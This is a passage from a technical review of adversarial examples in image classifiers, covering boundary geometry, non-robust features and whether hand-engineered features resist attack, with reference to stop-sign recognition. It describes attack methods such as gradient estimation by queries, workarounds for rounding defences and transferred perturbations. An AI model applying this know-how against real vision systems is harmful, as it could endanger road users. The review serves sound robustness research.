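Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a problem and a classifier for which adversarial inputs exist but an attacker with limited computing power has little chance of finding them. Ordinary image networks lack this protection, since an attacker can often fool them with a single gradient calculation.

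All of these problems are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether learning from natural data is similarly hard, and add that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images would look like. Photographs may have no hidden structure of this kind. The theorems show that a computational barrier could exist, but networks may be vulnerable simply because researchers have not yet found the right training method.

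### Applying the theorems to road images

The concentration theorem holds for any function from pictures to labels. A histogram of edge directions followed by a linear classifier divides the cube into regions just as a deep network does, so if the theorem explains the errors of driving networks, older recognisers would face the same limit. The hardness theorem also depends little on where the features come from, because the usual ways of training linear classifiers also work through averages. Neither theorem supports the claim that learning from raw sensor data causes the errors.

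The linear argument and the weak-signal model come closer to supporting it. In both, fragility depends on the number of slightly informative values that reach the classifier, and a camera frame contains a great many. Both imply that withholding weak signals should reduce accuracy but increase robustness, which experiments can test. Neither implies that every designed feature is safer than every learned one.

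To calculate a limit for stop signs seen from a car, one would need to know how thinly their images are spread through the space of all images and how far they lie from images of other signs. Shafahi and colleagues consider it impossible to know the exact properties of real image distributions. The measured volumes come from seeds, food and generated images, not roads. Changes in weather, lighting and viewing angle spread out the images in a class of signs, while the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels concentrates them, and no theorem determines which effect is larger.

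A few theorems concern particular kinds of networks rather than all classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks with random weights and cites other theorems on trained two-layer networks. Driving networks are trained and have many more than two layers.

The linear argument applies almost unchanged to sensor-to-control networks that output a steering command, because small shifts in many pixel values can add up to a large shift in the output even when there are no classes. The concentration theorem requires regions with boundaries, and a steering output has these only after a researcher sets an error threshold.

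The theorems also assume that an attacker can set each input value separately, within the limit, for one fixed picture. Few people at a roadside could do this, because paint or a sticker changes only part of the scene and the camera records it from a different distance and angle in every frame. Proving that an adversarial input exists therefore does not show that anyone could print it and put it on a sign.

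## Measurements and training experiments on image networks

The theorems don't establish where the boundaries of trained networks lie or which patterns in the data determine their position. Researchers have studied both questions experimentally, mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a quarter as many as for the stop sign picture.

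### The boundary in many directions at once

An ordinary attack finds one point beyond the boundary but does not show whether the region of wrong answers around it is narrow or broad. To find out, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in 50 directions around each of 100 test pictures. For each picture, they searched for the shortest change that made the network answer wrongly while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50.

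Their main comparison used two copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 got a different label after a change of up to a given length. The counts come from dividing the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report by each network's accuracy on unchanged pictures.

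| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each value by little more than one of the 256 brightness levels. A change of this length was nearly as damaging to the ordinary network along the tenth direction as along the first. The changes became visible only beyond the 50th direction for this network, and at about the 20th for the adversarially trained one.

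The boundary might be further away between the measured directions, so the researchers also measured the distance to it along 100 random mixtures of those directions for each picture. The distance grew smoothly as they mixed more directions, and most of the growth came with the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either one.

These distances contain opposing errors. The search finds good solutions but not provably shortest ones, so the true boundary may be closer than reported. The distances for the random mixtures may instead be too short, because the researchers kept only boundary points with valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, that could leave as few as 40% of the sampled directions, and the discarded ones probably included many of the longest distances.

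Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial inputs sit in isolated pockets, or with the idea that they sit behind sharp protrusions of the boundary. Fifty directions are enough to rule out a sharp protrusion, but they are under 2% of the 3,072, so most of the space remains unexplored. On handwritten digits the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, perhaps because most pixels in a digit are already close to pure black or pure white and have little room to change.

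### How curved the boundary is

The boundaries must be curved to produce these results. The shortest step to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction perpendicular to that step runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Ten classes give nine boundaries around each picture, which could account for a few directions but hardly for 50, unless the search missed the shortest steps by a wide margin.

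Curvature can be measured directly. Write $F = f_i - f_j$ for the difference between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one, so that $F = 0$ on the boundary. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 along the boundary and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $F$, the size of the curvature in that direction is

$$|\kappa(v)| = \frac{|v^\top H v|}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

With the usual piecewise-linear units, $H$ is zero almost everywhere because the function bends only where the linear pieces meet. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions of the network with smooth units. This change had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack.

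At every boundary point the researchers examined, the boundary curved towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more sharply in the directions the attack search had found than in random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the picture and flattened it, and it affected the boundary more than the network's design or accuracy did. The same pattern appeared in a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, although the researchers trained only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network and measured curvature in the larger one on only ten pictures.

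The network that better resists attack has the straighter boundary, which fits poorly with the explanation that networks are fragile because they are too linear. This flattening suggests that making a network more nonlinear is not in itself a remedy. It does not refute the argument that small changes add up, because that argument concerns how steeply the score changes, and a flat boundary can be near an input or far from it.

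Adversarial training pushed the decision boundary back and also changed which classes lay near each picture. The wrong answers around a picture became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the smaller network and for six in the larger one. The nearby classes were therefore not mainly similar-looking ones.

### How much of the space a class takes up

Paiton's group explored inputs near real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They defined the region for "cat" as every input to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 90%. To sample this region, they started with random pixel values and took gradient steps that raised the "cat" probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stopped as soon as the probability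 passed 90%, and repeated the process up to a million times per class.

They then estimated the dimension of the cloud of samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 10 for samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 for samples that vary equally in all 3,072 directions.

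The second estimate uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface with $d$ dimensions, the chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a number $t$ is $t^{-d}$. Along a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases, but in 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. The researchers fit $d$ to the observed ratios. In high dimensions, the method needs more samples than can be collected, so its results there are lower bounds.

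For a network that was 94.78% accurate on ordinary pictures but had no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The paper's opening figure compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large by either one.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Strictly speaking, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for every network with continuous outputs, because a small enough change in any direction leaves a "cat" probability of 95% above 90%. The estimates describe how the samples spread, and the samples began as noise that spreads equally in every direction. A million pictures of untouched noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, since a finite sample falls slightly short of the full 3,072. We should therefore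 expect a figure of about 3,060 if the search had to change the noise only slightly before the network assigned "cat" a high probability.

That is still striking, but it is a fact about distance, so it is not independent evidence that high dimension causes the short distance. The comparison with photographs is also uneven. A person would recognise a cat in a photograph with some added grain, so the set of pictures that people would call cats is much larger than the set of clean photographs in a collection.

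### The distance formula and the 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to fragility through a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The sixths arise because the difference between two numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness adds that much to the squared distance, because nothing in the ellipsoid can make up the difference. In the other $d$ directions, the picture lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first $R$ of that.

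With $D = 3{,}072$, raising $d$ from 20 to 3,060 cuts the first term from about 509 to 2. The total then depends on the second term, and therefore on the ellipsoid's size. If $R$ is 20, the squared distance falls to about 9. If $R$ is 1, it is still about 468, hardly less than the 512 expected between two random pictures. A high-dimensional region is close to everything only if it is also wide. The researchers partly concede this when they say that dimension alone cannot determine the distance.

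The measurements covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Their robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower measured dimension, and noise images were further from those regions. Real photographs were slightly closer to the regions than noise was, but the order of the networks by distance was the same. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, which is 25 times the ratio for photographs.

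In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for "deer", "dog" and "horse" had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some were recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000, and all the samples looked like noise. This is the study's most persuasive part, because the search for an image that a robust network classifies as "deer" must move far from the noise and sometimes ends at something a person would also call a deer.

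The link between the dimension of these regions and fragility is only a correlation. None of the 18 networks had been trained to shrink its regions, so adversarial training may have reduced both the dimension and the fragility without one causing the other. The researchers left out networks with masked gradients, which would have been much slower to sample. They argue that smaller regions are a precondition for robustness, but showing this would require shrinking the regions directly and checking whether robust accuracy rose.

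The gaps were similar for larger images. On nine classes from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50's regions had participation ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528, while the photographs had about 20. The researchers also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Its regions were just as large, and a string of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". However, they counted an image as a match only if it scored at least 0.6, and real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description. The region they measured for CLIP therefore excludes most photographs of the thing described.

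### The same pictures at higher resolution

Camera frames are far larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so it matters whether extra pixels make a network harder or easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training separate networks at each size. Using the same pictures kept the content constant, whereas collections with different picture sizes also differ in content. They used the same three collections as for their volume estimates, which have 15 classes of seeds, 30 classes of food and one class for each image-generating program. With four network designs and four kinds of training or defence, this came to 192 networks.

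The measure for each network was the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the food pictures, this fell from $1.35 \times 10^{-5}$ at 64 pixels a side to $1.72 \times 10^{-6}$ at 400. The typical change to a pixel value therefore fell from about one brightness level to a third of a level. Among the most robust networks at each size, the mean squared change fell about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the generated images.

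Whether the attacks became smaller depends on the measure. A picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, so the total change can grow even as each value changes less. For the most robust food networks, the Euclidean length of the whole change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the extra pixels had given the attacker nothing new, as when each pixel is copied into a block, the change per value would have stayed the same and the length would have grown just over sixfold. The extra detail therefore helped the attacker, but by less than the drop in change per value would imply. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated images, even the total length fell, from about 0.29 to 0.16.

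The networks built on CLIP help to narrow down the cause. CLIP's image encoder always receives 224 by 224 pixels, so its input did not grow with the resolution of the original picture. The squared change needed on food pictures still fell more than sixfold. The higher resolution gave the attacker finer control over the picture but gave the network no more values to process. The convolutional networks also received more values, so the two effects are harder to separate in their results.

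Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change than forcing any wrong label, but the gap narrowed as the resolution rose. All this happened even though the classes filled a smaller share of the space at higher resolution, which should leave more room for a robust classifier. The researchers conclude that the cause could be how the data are arranged or how the networks are built, and that they cannot tell which from their experiments.

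### A definition of non-robust features

The measurements so far show where the boundary lies, but not why training puts it there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks rely on non-robust features, like the weak features in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Several researchers worked on both papers, and the later one defines the idea in general terms and tests it on photographs.

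They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

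$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on both the data and the set of allowed changes $\Delta(x)$, which people choose.

In the earlier artificial problem, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 does not change it. The average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the same shift changes it to about −0.95.

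Fragile features can arise with only two measurements. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow bell curves with different centres, where the best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, while a second has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The first alone gives the right label about 84% of the time and gets a weight of 1, while the second is right about 98% of the time and gets a weight of 200. A typical input scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.03 takes 6 off the score and reverses the classification.

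In this model, adversarial training gives the second measurement less weight, as if it were noisier than it is. This lowers the classifier's accuracy here, but the researchers also give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary training still picks a fragile one.

### Training on relabelled pictures

To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they then chose a new class, ran a targeted attack towards it with a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5, and replaced the correct label with the new one. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer".

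The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures with their correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. If the attacks had merely exploited random faults in the first network, the new one would have had nothing to learn and should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing.

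One objection is that some ordinary, visible features might have leaked into the new labels. A targeted attack might make a cat look slightly more like a deer, even to a person. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy, in a published comment that Ilyas and colleagues cite. To address the objection, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment in which they moved every class to the next one in the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". A network that learned the visible shapes would now classify a test cat as a deer and get nearly everything wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the added changes, even though the visible shapes predicted the training labels perfectly.

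The researchers repeated both versions on larger ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups, with changes of length up to 3. The networks scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. These scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories in the nine groups are dogs. If the test pictures kept those proportions, a network that labelled every picture "dog" would score 58%.

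A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns instead. For each training picture, the researchers recorded the values in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted a different, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same values. The new picture should contain the patterns that the robust network used, while anything else in it came from an unrelated picture and could not predict the original picture's label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test pictures.

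| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures thus produced a moderately robust network, which is evidence against the view that the training procedure alone causes the vulnerability. It does not show that a data set can be cleaned without adversarial training, because the patterns came from an adversarially trained network. Training on the rebuilt pictures also recovered less than a third of that network's robust accuracy at the larger limit.

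The researchers also used the relabelled pictures to test whether shared non-robust features explain why attacks transfer between networks. They trained five network designs on them and compared the scores with how often attacks made on the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each design. Designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often. With only five designs, the evidence is thin, but it is what we should expect if different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

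### Bugs or features

Ilyas and colleagues claim more in their paper's title than their experiments can support, though they are more careful in the text. Preetum Nakkiran gave a counterexample in a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, he constructed adversarial changes that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and found that a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. These changes exploit a fault in one trained network and contain no pattern that helps predict the label. Adversarial inputs could therefore exist even if the data had no useful, non-robust features.

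Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features do not account for every adversarial input. They claim only that these features are enough to make a network vulnerable. They also point out that Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer, since changes without a shared pattern did not transfer, and a new network learned nothing from them.

Together, the two results make relabelling a test for distinguishing the two kinds of attack. If a new network trained on the attacked and relabelled pictures does well on ordinary ones, at least some of the changes used patterns in the data. If it does no better than guessing, the changes probably exploited faults of the first network. The test applies to a whole set of attacks and cannot classify a single picture. A score of 43.7% is not the proportion of attacks that use useful patterns, because one change could combine such a pattern with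 a fault. Nakkiran built his changes to avoid transfer, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how common they are among ordinary attacks.

A fault peculiar to one network might disappear when the network is retrained, and a second, independently trained network would often give a different output, which would expose the error. But a pattern in the data would probably cause both networks to make the same error, so a manufacturer that relied on two sign recognisers trained on similar pictures would have less protection than it seemed to have.

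### Where the explanations agree and compete

The geometric findings are compatible with either kind of cause. Paiton's group showed that the nearby misclassified images fill broad regions rather than tiny isolated holes. But a fault in one network can also be broad, and nobody relabelled the images along those 50 directions to test whether a new network could learn from them.

Salvatore and colleagues regard their account as a rival to that of Ilyas's group. They argue that if networks were fragile only because of certain features, a robust network would ignore those features, but instead its class regions shrink as a whole. The two accounts may be closer than this suggests, because the shrinking may itself be a consequence of dropping non-robust features. If a network responds to thousands of faint patterns, a search from almost any starting noise can reach a confident "cat", because some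 combination of small changes always strengthens enough of those patterns. Without them, the search has to produce something that looks like a cat, which would also make the region smaller. This could be tested by training a new network only on one network's noisy "cats" and "trucks". If the noise contains useful patterns, the new network should learn something about real cats and trucks.

The resolution experiments give the feature account some indirect support. The required change fell most steeply for the generated images, where a network has to tell which program made a picture from faint traces rather than from what the picture shows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution may matter more when a task depends on such weak cues. If so, recognising a stop sign, which has a large shape and strong colour, might suffer less from extra pixels than one would expect from their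 most extreme figures.

The experiments weaken two older explanations of adversarial inputs. The relabelled pictures helped a second network classify new photographs. That counts against overfitting as the cause, because a network that overfits learns accidents of its particular training pictures, and these would not help with new ones. Some networks also reach substantial robust accuracy on these same data sets, so high-dimensional geometry can at most limit how robust a network becomes, rather than making robust classifiers impossible.

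None of these four studies used driving scenes. CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks, but each fills most of a tiny picture, and the network only has to classify it. A driving network has to locate several objects of different sizes in a large frame. Traffic signs also differ from most photographed objects because they have bold shapes and colours designed to be recognised at a distance, so a sign recogniser has strong features to learn from. The shifted-label experiment gives reason to doubt that these features are enough to keep it from learning fragile patterns, since the networks in that experiment learned such patterns even when visible shapes predicted every training label.

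## Learned features compared with hand-engineered features

If networks learn fragile patterns whenever the pixels contain them, an obvious remedy is to replace the classifier's pixel input with hand-engineered features, which are measurements chosen by a designer. This remedy assumes that networks are vulnerable to attack because they lack such features. Unlike learned features, hand-engineered features discard information and cannot be adjusted by training. Either difference might protect a classifier, so the two need separate tests.

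### Changes that never reach the classifier

Suppose a program converts the stop sign picture to shades of grey before it builds a histogram of edge directions. The conversion reduces the picture from 12,288 values to 4,096, which removes two-thirds of the independent directions in which an attacker could change it. For example, raising the red in a pixel and lowering the green so that the grey level stays the same has no effect on the histogram. Adding the same amount to every pixel has no effect either, because edges are differences in brightness.

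Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, discarded information by rounding every pixel in images of handwritten digits to 0 or 1 before passing them to a network. In MNIST, the dataset they used, about 82% of pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, so rounding removes small changes to these pixels. This raised robust accuracy from 0% to 74.64% without adversarial training. When they added adversarial training and tested against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.35, the network with rounding kept 87.13% accuracy, compared with 34.88% for adversarial training alone.

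They also prove a theorem about an ideal version of this step, which replaces each input with the nearest picture on a list of all the clean pictures. They assume that any two pictures of different classes on the list are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. An attacker who moves a picture by at most $\varepsilon$ leaves it closer to its original than to any picture of another class, so the replacement always has the right class. A linear classifier that is correct on the whole list is therefore correct on every attacked input. The proof is sound, but the classifier would be unnecessary for anyone who had such a list, because they could label the pictures on it directly.

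Rounding to 0 or 1 is a workable substitute only because digits are nearly black and white. If an attacker moves a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, rounding turns that into a change from 0 to 1, which is fifty times larger. About a tenth of MNIST pixels lie between the extremes, spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can still flip roughly 60 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Most pixels in a photograph of a road lie between the extremes, so rounding would not work as a substitute there.

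A related idea is to pass fewer features to the classifier. Earlier work had concluded that this weakens security, but *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) reports that it forced attackers to distort the input more, in relative terms, although the classifier's accuracy could fall. The total distortion was not necessarily larger, since there was less input to distort.

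### Sensitive directions in a fixed feature

Discarding two-thirds of the directions still leaves the attacker more than 4,000, and the histogram is very sensitive to some of them. For example, an attacker could add vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately 8 brightness levels lighter and 8 darker, to a part of the stop sign where the brightness hardly varies. The program measures an edge at each pixel by subtracting the brightness of the pixel on its left from that of the pixel on its right, so the stripes change the measured difference by 16 levels at every pixel, all in one edge direction. Because that part of the sign was nearly uniform, the histogram's rescaling step makes these faint stripes count for about as much as a real edge elsewhere in the picture.

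The rim of the sign is much harder to disturb than the plain patches. If the red face and the background differ by 130 brightness levels, a change of 16 levels alters that difference by only about an eighth. Whether the classifier can be fooled therefore depends on how heavily it learns to weight the rim relative to the plain patches.

Some designed features are guaranteed not to magnify perturbations in this way. The wavelet scattering transform compares a picture with short wave patterns of several sizes and directions, keeps the strength of each match, averages it over a neighbourhood, and repeats the process. When the input changes, the output changes by no more than the input did, measured in Euclidean distance. However, this guarantee does not limit how close together the transform can bring different classes. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 10 apart in pixel values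 but only 0.4 apart after the transform. A perturbation of length 0.5 could then move the cat's features 0.3 toward the dog's, which is within the guarantee but past the halfway point.

### Attacking fixed features directly

The clearest test of fixed features is to put them in front of a classifier and attack the whole system with full knowledge of it. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, did this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. They tested the scattering transform and a bank of Gabor filters, small striped patterns that each respond to edges of a particular direction and width. An earlier group had chosen these filters to match measurements from monkey visual cortex. A small convolutional network classified the output. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack is a standard set of several strong attacks.

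| First stage | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fixed scattering transform, random noise added | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Fixed Gabor filters | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Fixed Gabor filters, neuron-like noise added | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

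Without noise, systems using either kind of fixed feature had essentially no robust accuracy under this attack, the same as an ordinary network. So keeping the first stage fixed during training did not help. The later layers were still learned and may have caused the failure, but most proposals for hand-engineered features also put a trained classifier after them. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether discarding information helps, because the scattering transform keeps most of the information in the image.

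Adding noise improved robustness, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points for the scattering transform in the table. The size of the improvement is uncertain. AutoAttack should do at least about as much damage as projected gradient descent, and it did against the adversarially trained network, but it did much less against the noisy systems, most likely because the randomness made it less effective. Robust accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound, so the lower figure, from projected gradient descent, is the better estimate, though an attack better suited to noise might reduce it further. That figure is already below the adversarially trained network's result.

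The earlier group had reported that its monkey-inspired filters made a network about as robust as adversarial training does. Su and Kempe traced the difference between their results and the earlier ones to the strength of the attack, which in the earlier tests was a sixteenth of the usual limit. A fixed feature can look safe because it has only been tested against weak attacks.

### Steps without a usable gradient

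Hand-designed systems often contain steps, such as rounding, that block gradient attacks. The output of a rounding step stays constant until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no thresholds, has the same property. The decision boundary may be just as close to the input as it would be without these steps, but a gradient attack can't find it. Biggio and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem with their neural networks for PDF files.

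An attacker can get around the rounding step in several ways. One is to replace it with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, then check the result on the real system. The 74.64% that Eykholt and colleagues measured for rounded digits is therefore an upper bound that depends on how well the attack handled the rounding.

Another way is to query the system with small changes to the input and see how its scores change. A simple estimate of the full gradient for the stop sign picture takes 12,289 queries, one for the original and one for a small change to each value. More efficient searches need fewer. Hayes and Danezis used only output scores to fool random forests (collections of decision trees), support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers that worked on raw pixels. This matters for the argument about learned features because those classifiers are not deep networks, and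 some have no gradient.

The attacker can also make the perturbation on a neural network and hope that it transfers.

### Attacks transferred to edge histograms

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether perturbations made against a neural network also fool classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, then used the fast gradient sign method and ten steps of projected gradient descent to make perturbations against VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network that classified 89% of new pictures correctly. They then converted the pictures to greyscale, calculated the histograms and passed them to five kinds of classifier, including a small neural network.

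The researchers tested eight configurations, varying cell size, the number of edge directions and the number of cells per block. Seven used different histograms, and the eighth repeated the basic one with the attack limit doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. At 4/255, the single-step attack reduced the accuracy of the non-neural classifiers by between 16.6% (from 71.6% to 59.7%) and 59.1% (from 78.0% to 31.9%) in relative terms. At 8/255, the largest drop was 82.3%.

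Most of these figures have a serious flaw because the researchers attacked the same pictures they had used to train each classifier. A classifier that has partly memorised its training pictures can lose accuracy when they change in any way. The table compares each classifier's cross-validated accuracy on unseen pictures with its accuracy on the training pictures before and after the single-step attack, all in per cent. All rows use the basic histogram.

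| Classifier | Unseen pictures | Training pictures | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 17.7 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 14.9 |

The kernel support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary around individual training pictures, fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, but it had scored only 33.4% on unseen pictures without any attack. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a picture the majority label of the three most similar training pictures, and for an unchanged training picture one of those three is the picture itself. At 4/255, this classifier and the decision tree also fell close to their ordinary accuracy on unseen pictures. These losses could come mostly from the classifiers no longer benefiting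 from having memorised the training pictures.

The linear classifier gives better evidence because it had memorised almost nothing. Its score fell by 14.6 percentage points, from 42.0% to 27.4%, well below its score on unseen pictures. At 8/255, the scores of all four classifiers fell far below their scores on unseen pictures and approached the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations were clearly damaging the histograms.

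It is less clear that the damage was adversarial, because Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, which would have taken little effort. Random changes mostly cancel in a linear classifier on raw pixels, but edge strengths can't cancel because they are never negative, so random noise in a smooth area adds to the tally for every edge direction. Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to 64 pixels also leaves it unusually smooth, which makes added noise stand out. Random noise of the same size might therefore have caused a good part of the same loss.

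The reported cosine similarity between original and attacked pictures at 8/255 is about 0.83, but for ordinary pixel values a change that small should give about 0.998. Either the changes were larger than stated or the calculation used something other than the pixel values. The researchers also did not repeat their runs. The small neural network scored 48.5% in one run and 42.0% in another on identical clean histograms, so differences of a few points mean little.

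The researchers also tested the attacked pictures on AlexNet, which learns its features from pixels. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 77% under the single-step attack. This loss is similar to the linear classifier's in percentage points but less than half as large in relative terms. Despite its flaws, the experiment supports the conclusion that the histogram protected the classifier no better than learned features did on either measure. The paper's claim that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems goes much further than the evidence from one data set, one source network and transferred attacks can justify.

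### Why the single step did more damage

For every classifier and configuration, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy more than projected gradient descent did. Against VGG16 itself, projected gradient descent was the stronger attack, as is usual. Accuracy fell to about 18% under the fast gradient sign method and 1% under projected gradient descent. Hsain and colleagues suggest that projected gradient descent, which is iterative, fits details of VGG16 that are lost in the conversion to a histogram, while the single-step fast gradient sign method disrupts simple edges.

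The claim about edges has some support. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) cites a finding by Yosinski and co-workers that the early layers of image networks learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs whatever the task. A perturbation that disrupts such filters should also disrupt a histogram of edge directions.

Hand-engineered features may have little to do with why the single-step attack did more harm than the iterative one, because the same thing happened with AlexNet, which kept about 83% accuracy under the iterative attack and 77% under the single-step attack. Perturbation size is a simpler cause that may also contribute. The single-step attack changes every pixel value by the full limit, while the iterative attack can change many values by less, so the single-step perturbation is usually larger in Euclidean length. If the target responds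 mainly to the total amount of disturbance, the larger perturbation should do more harm. Comparing the attacks at equal Euclidean length would show how much of the gap is due to size.

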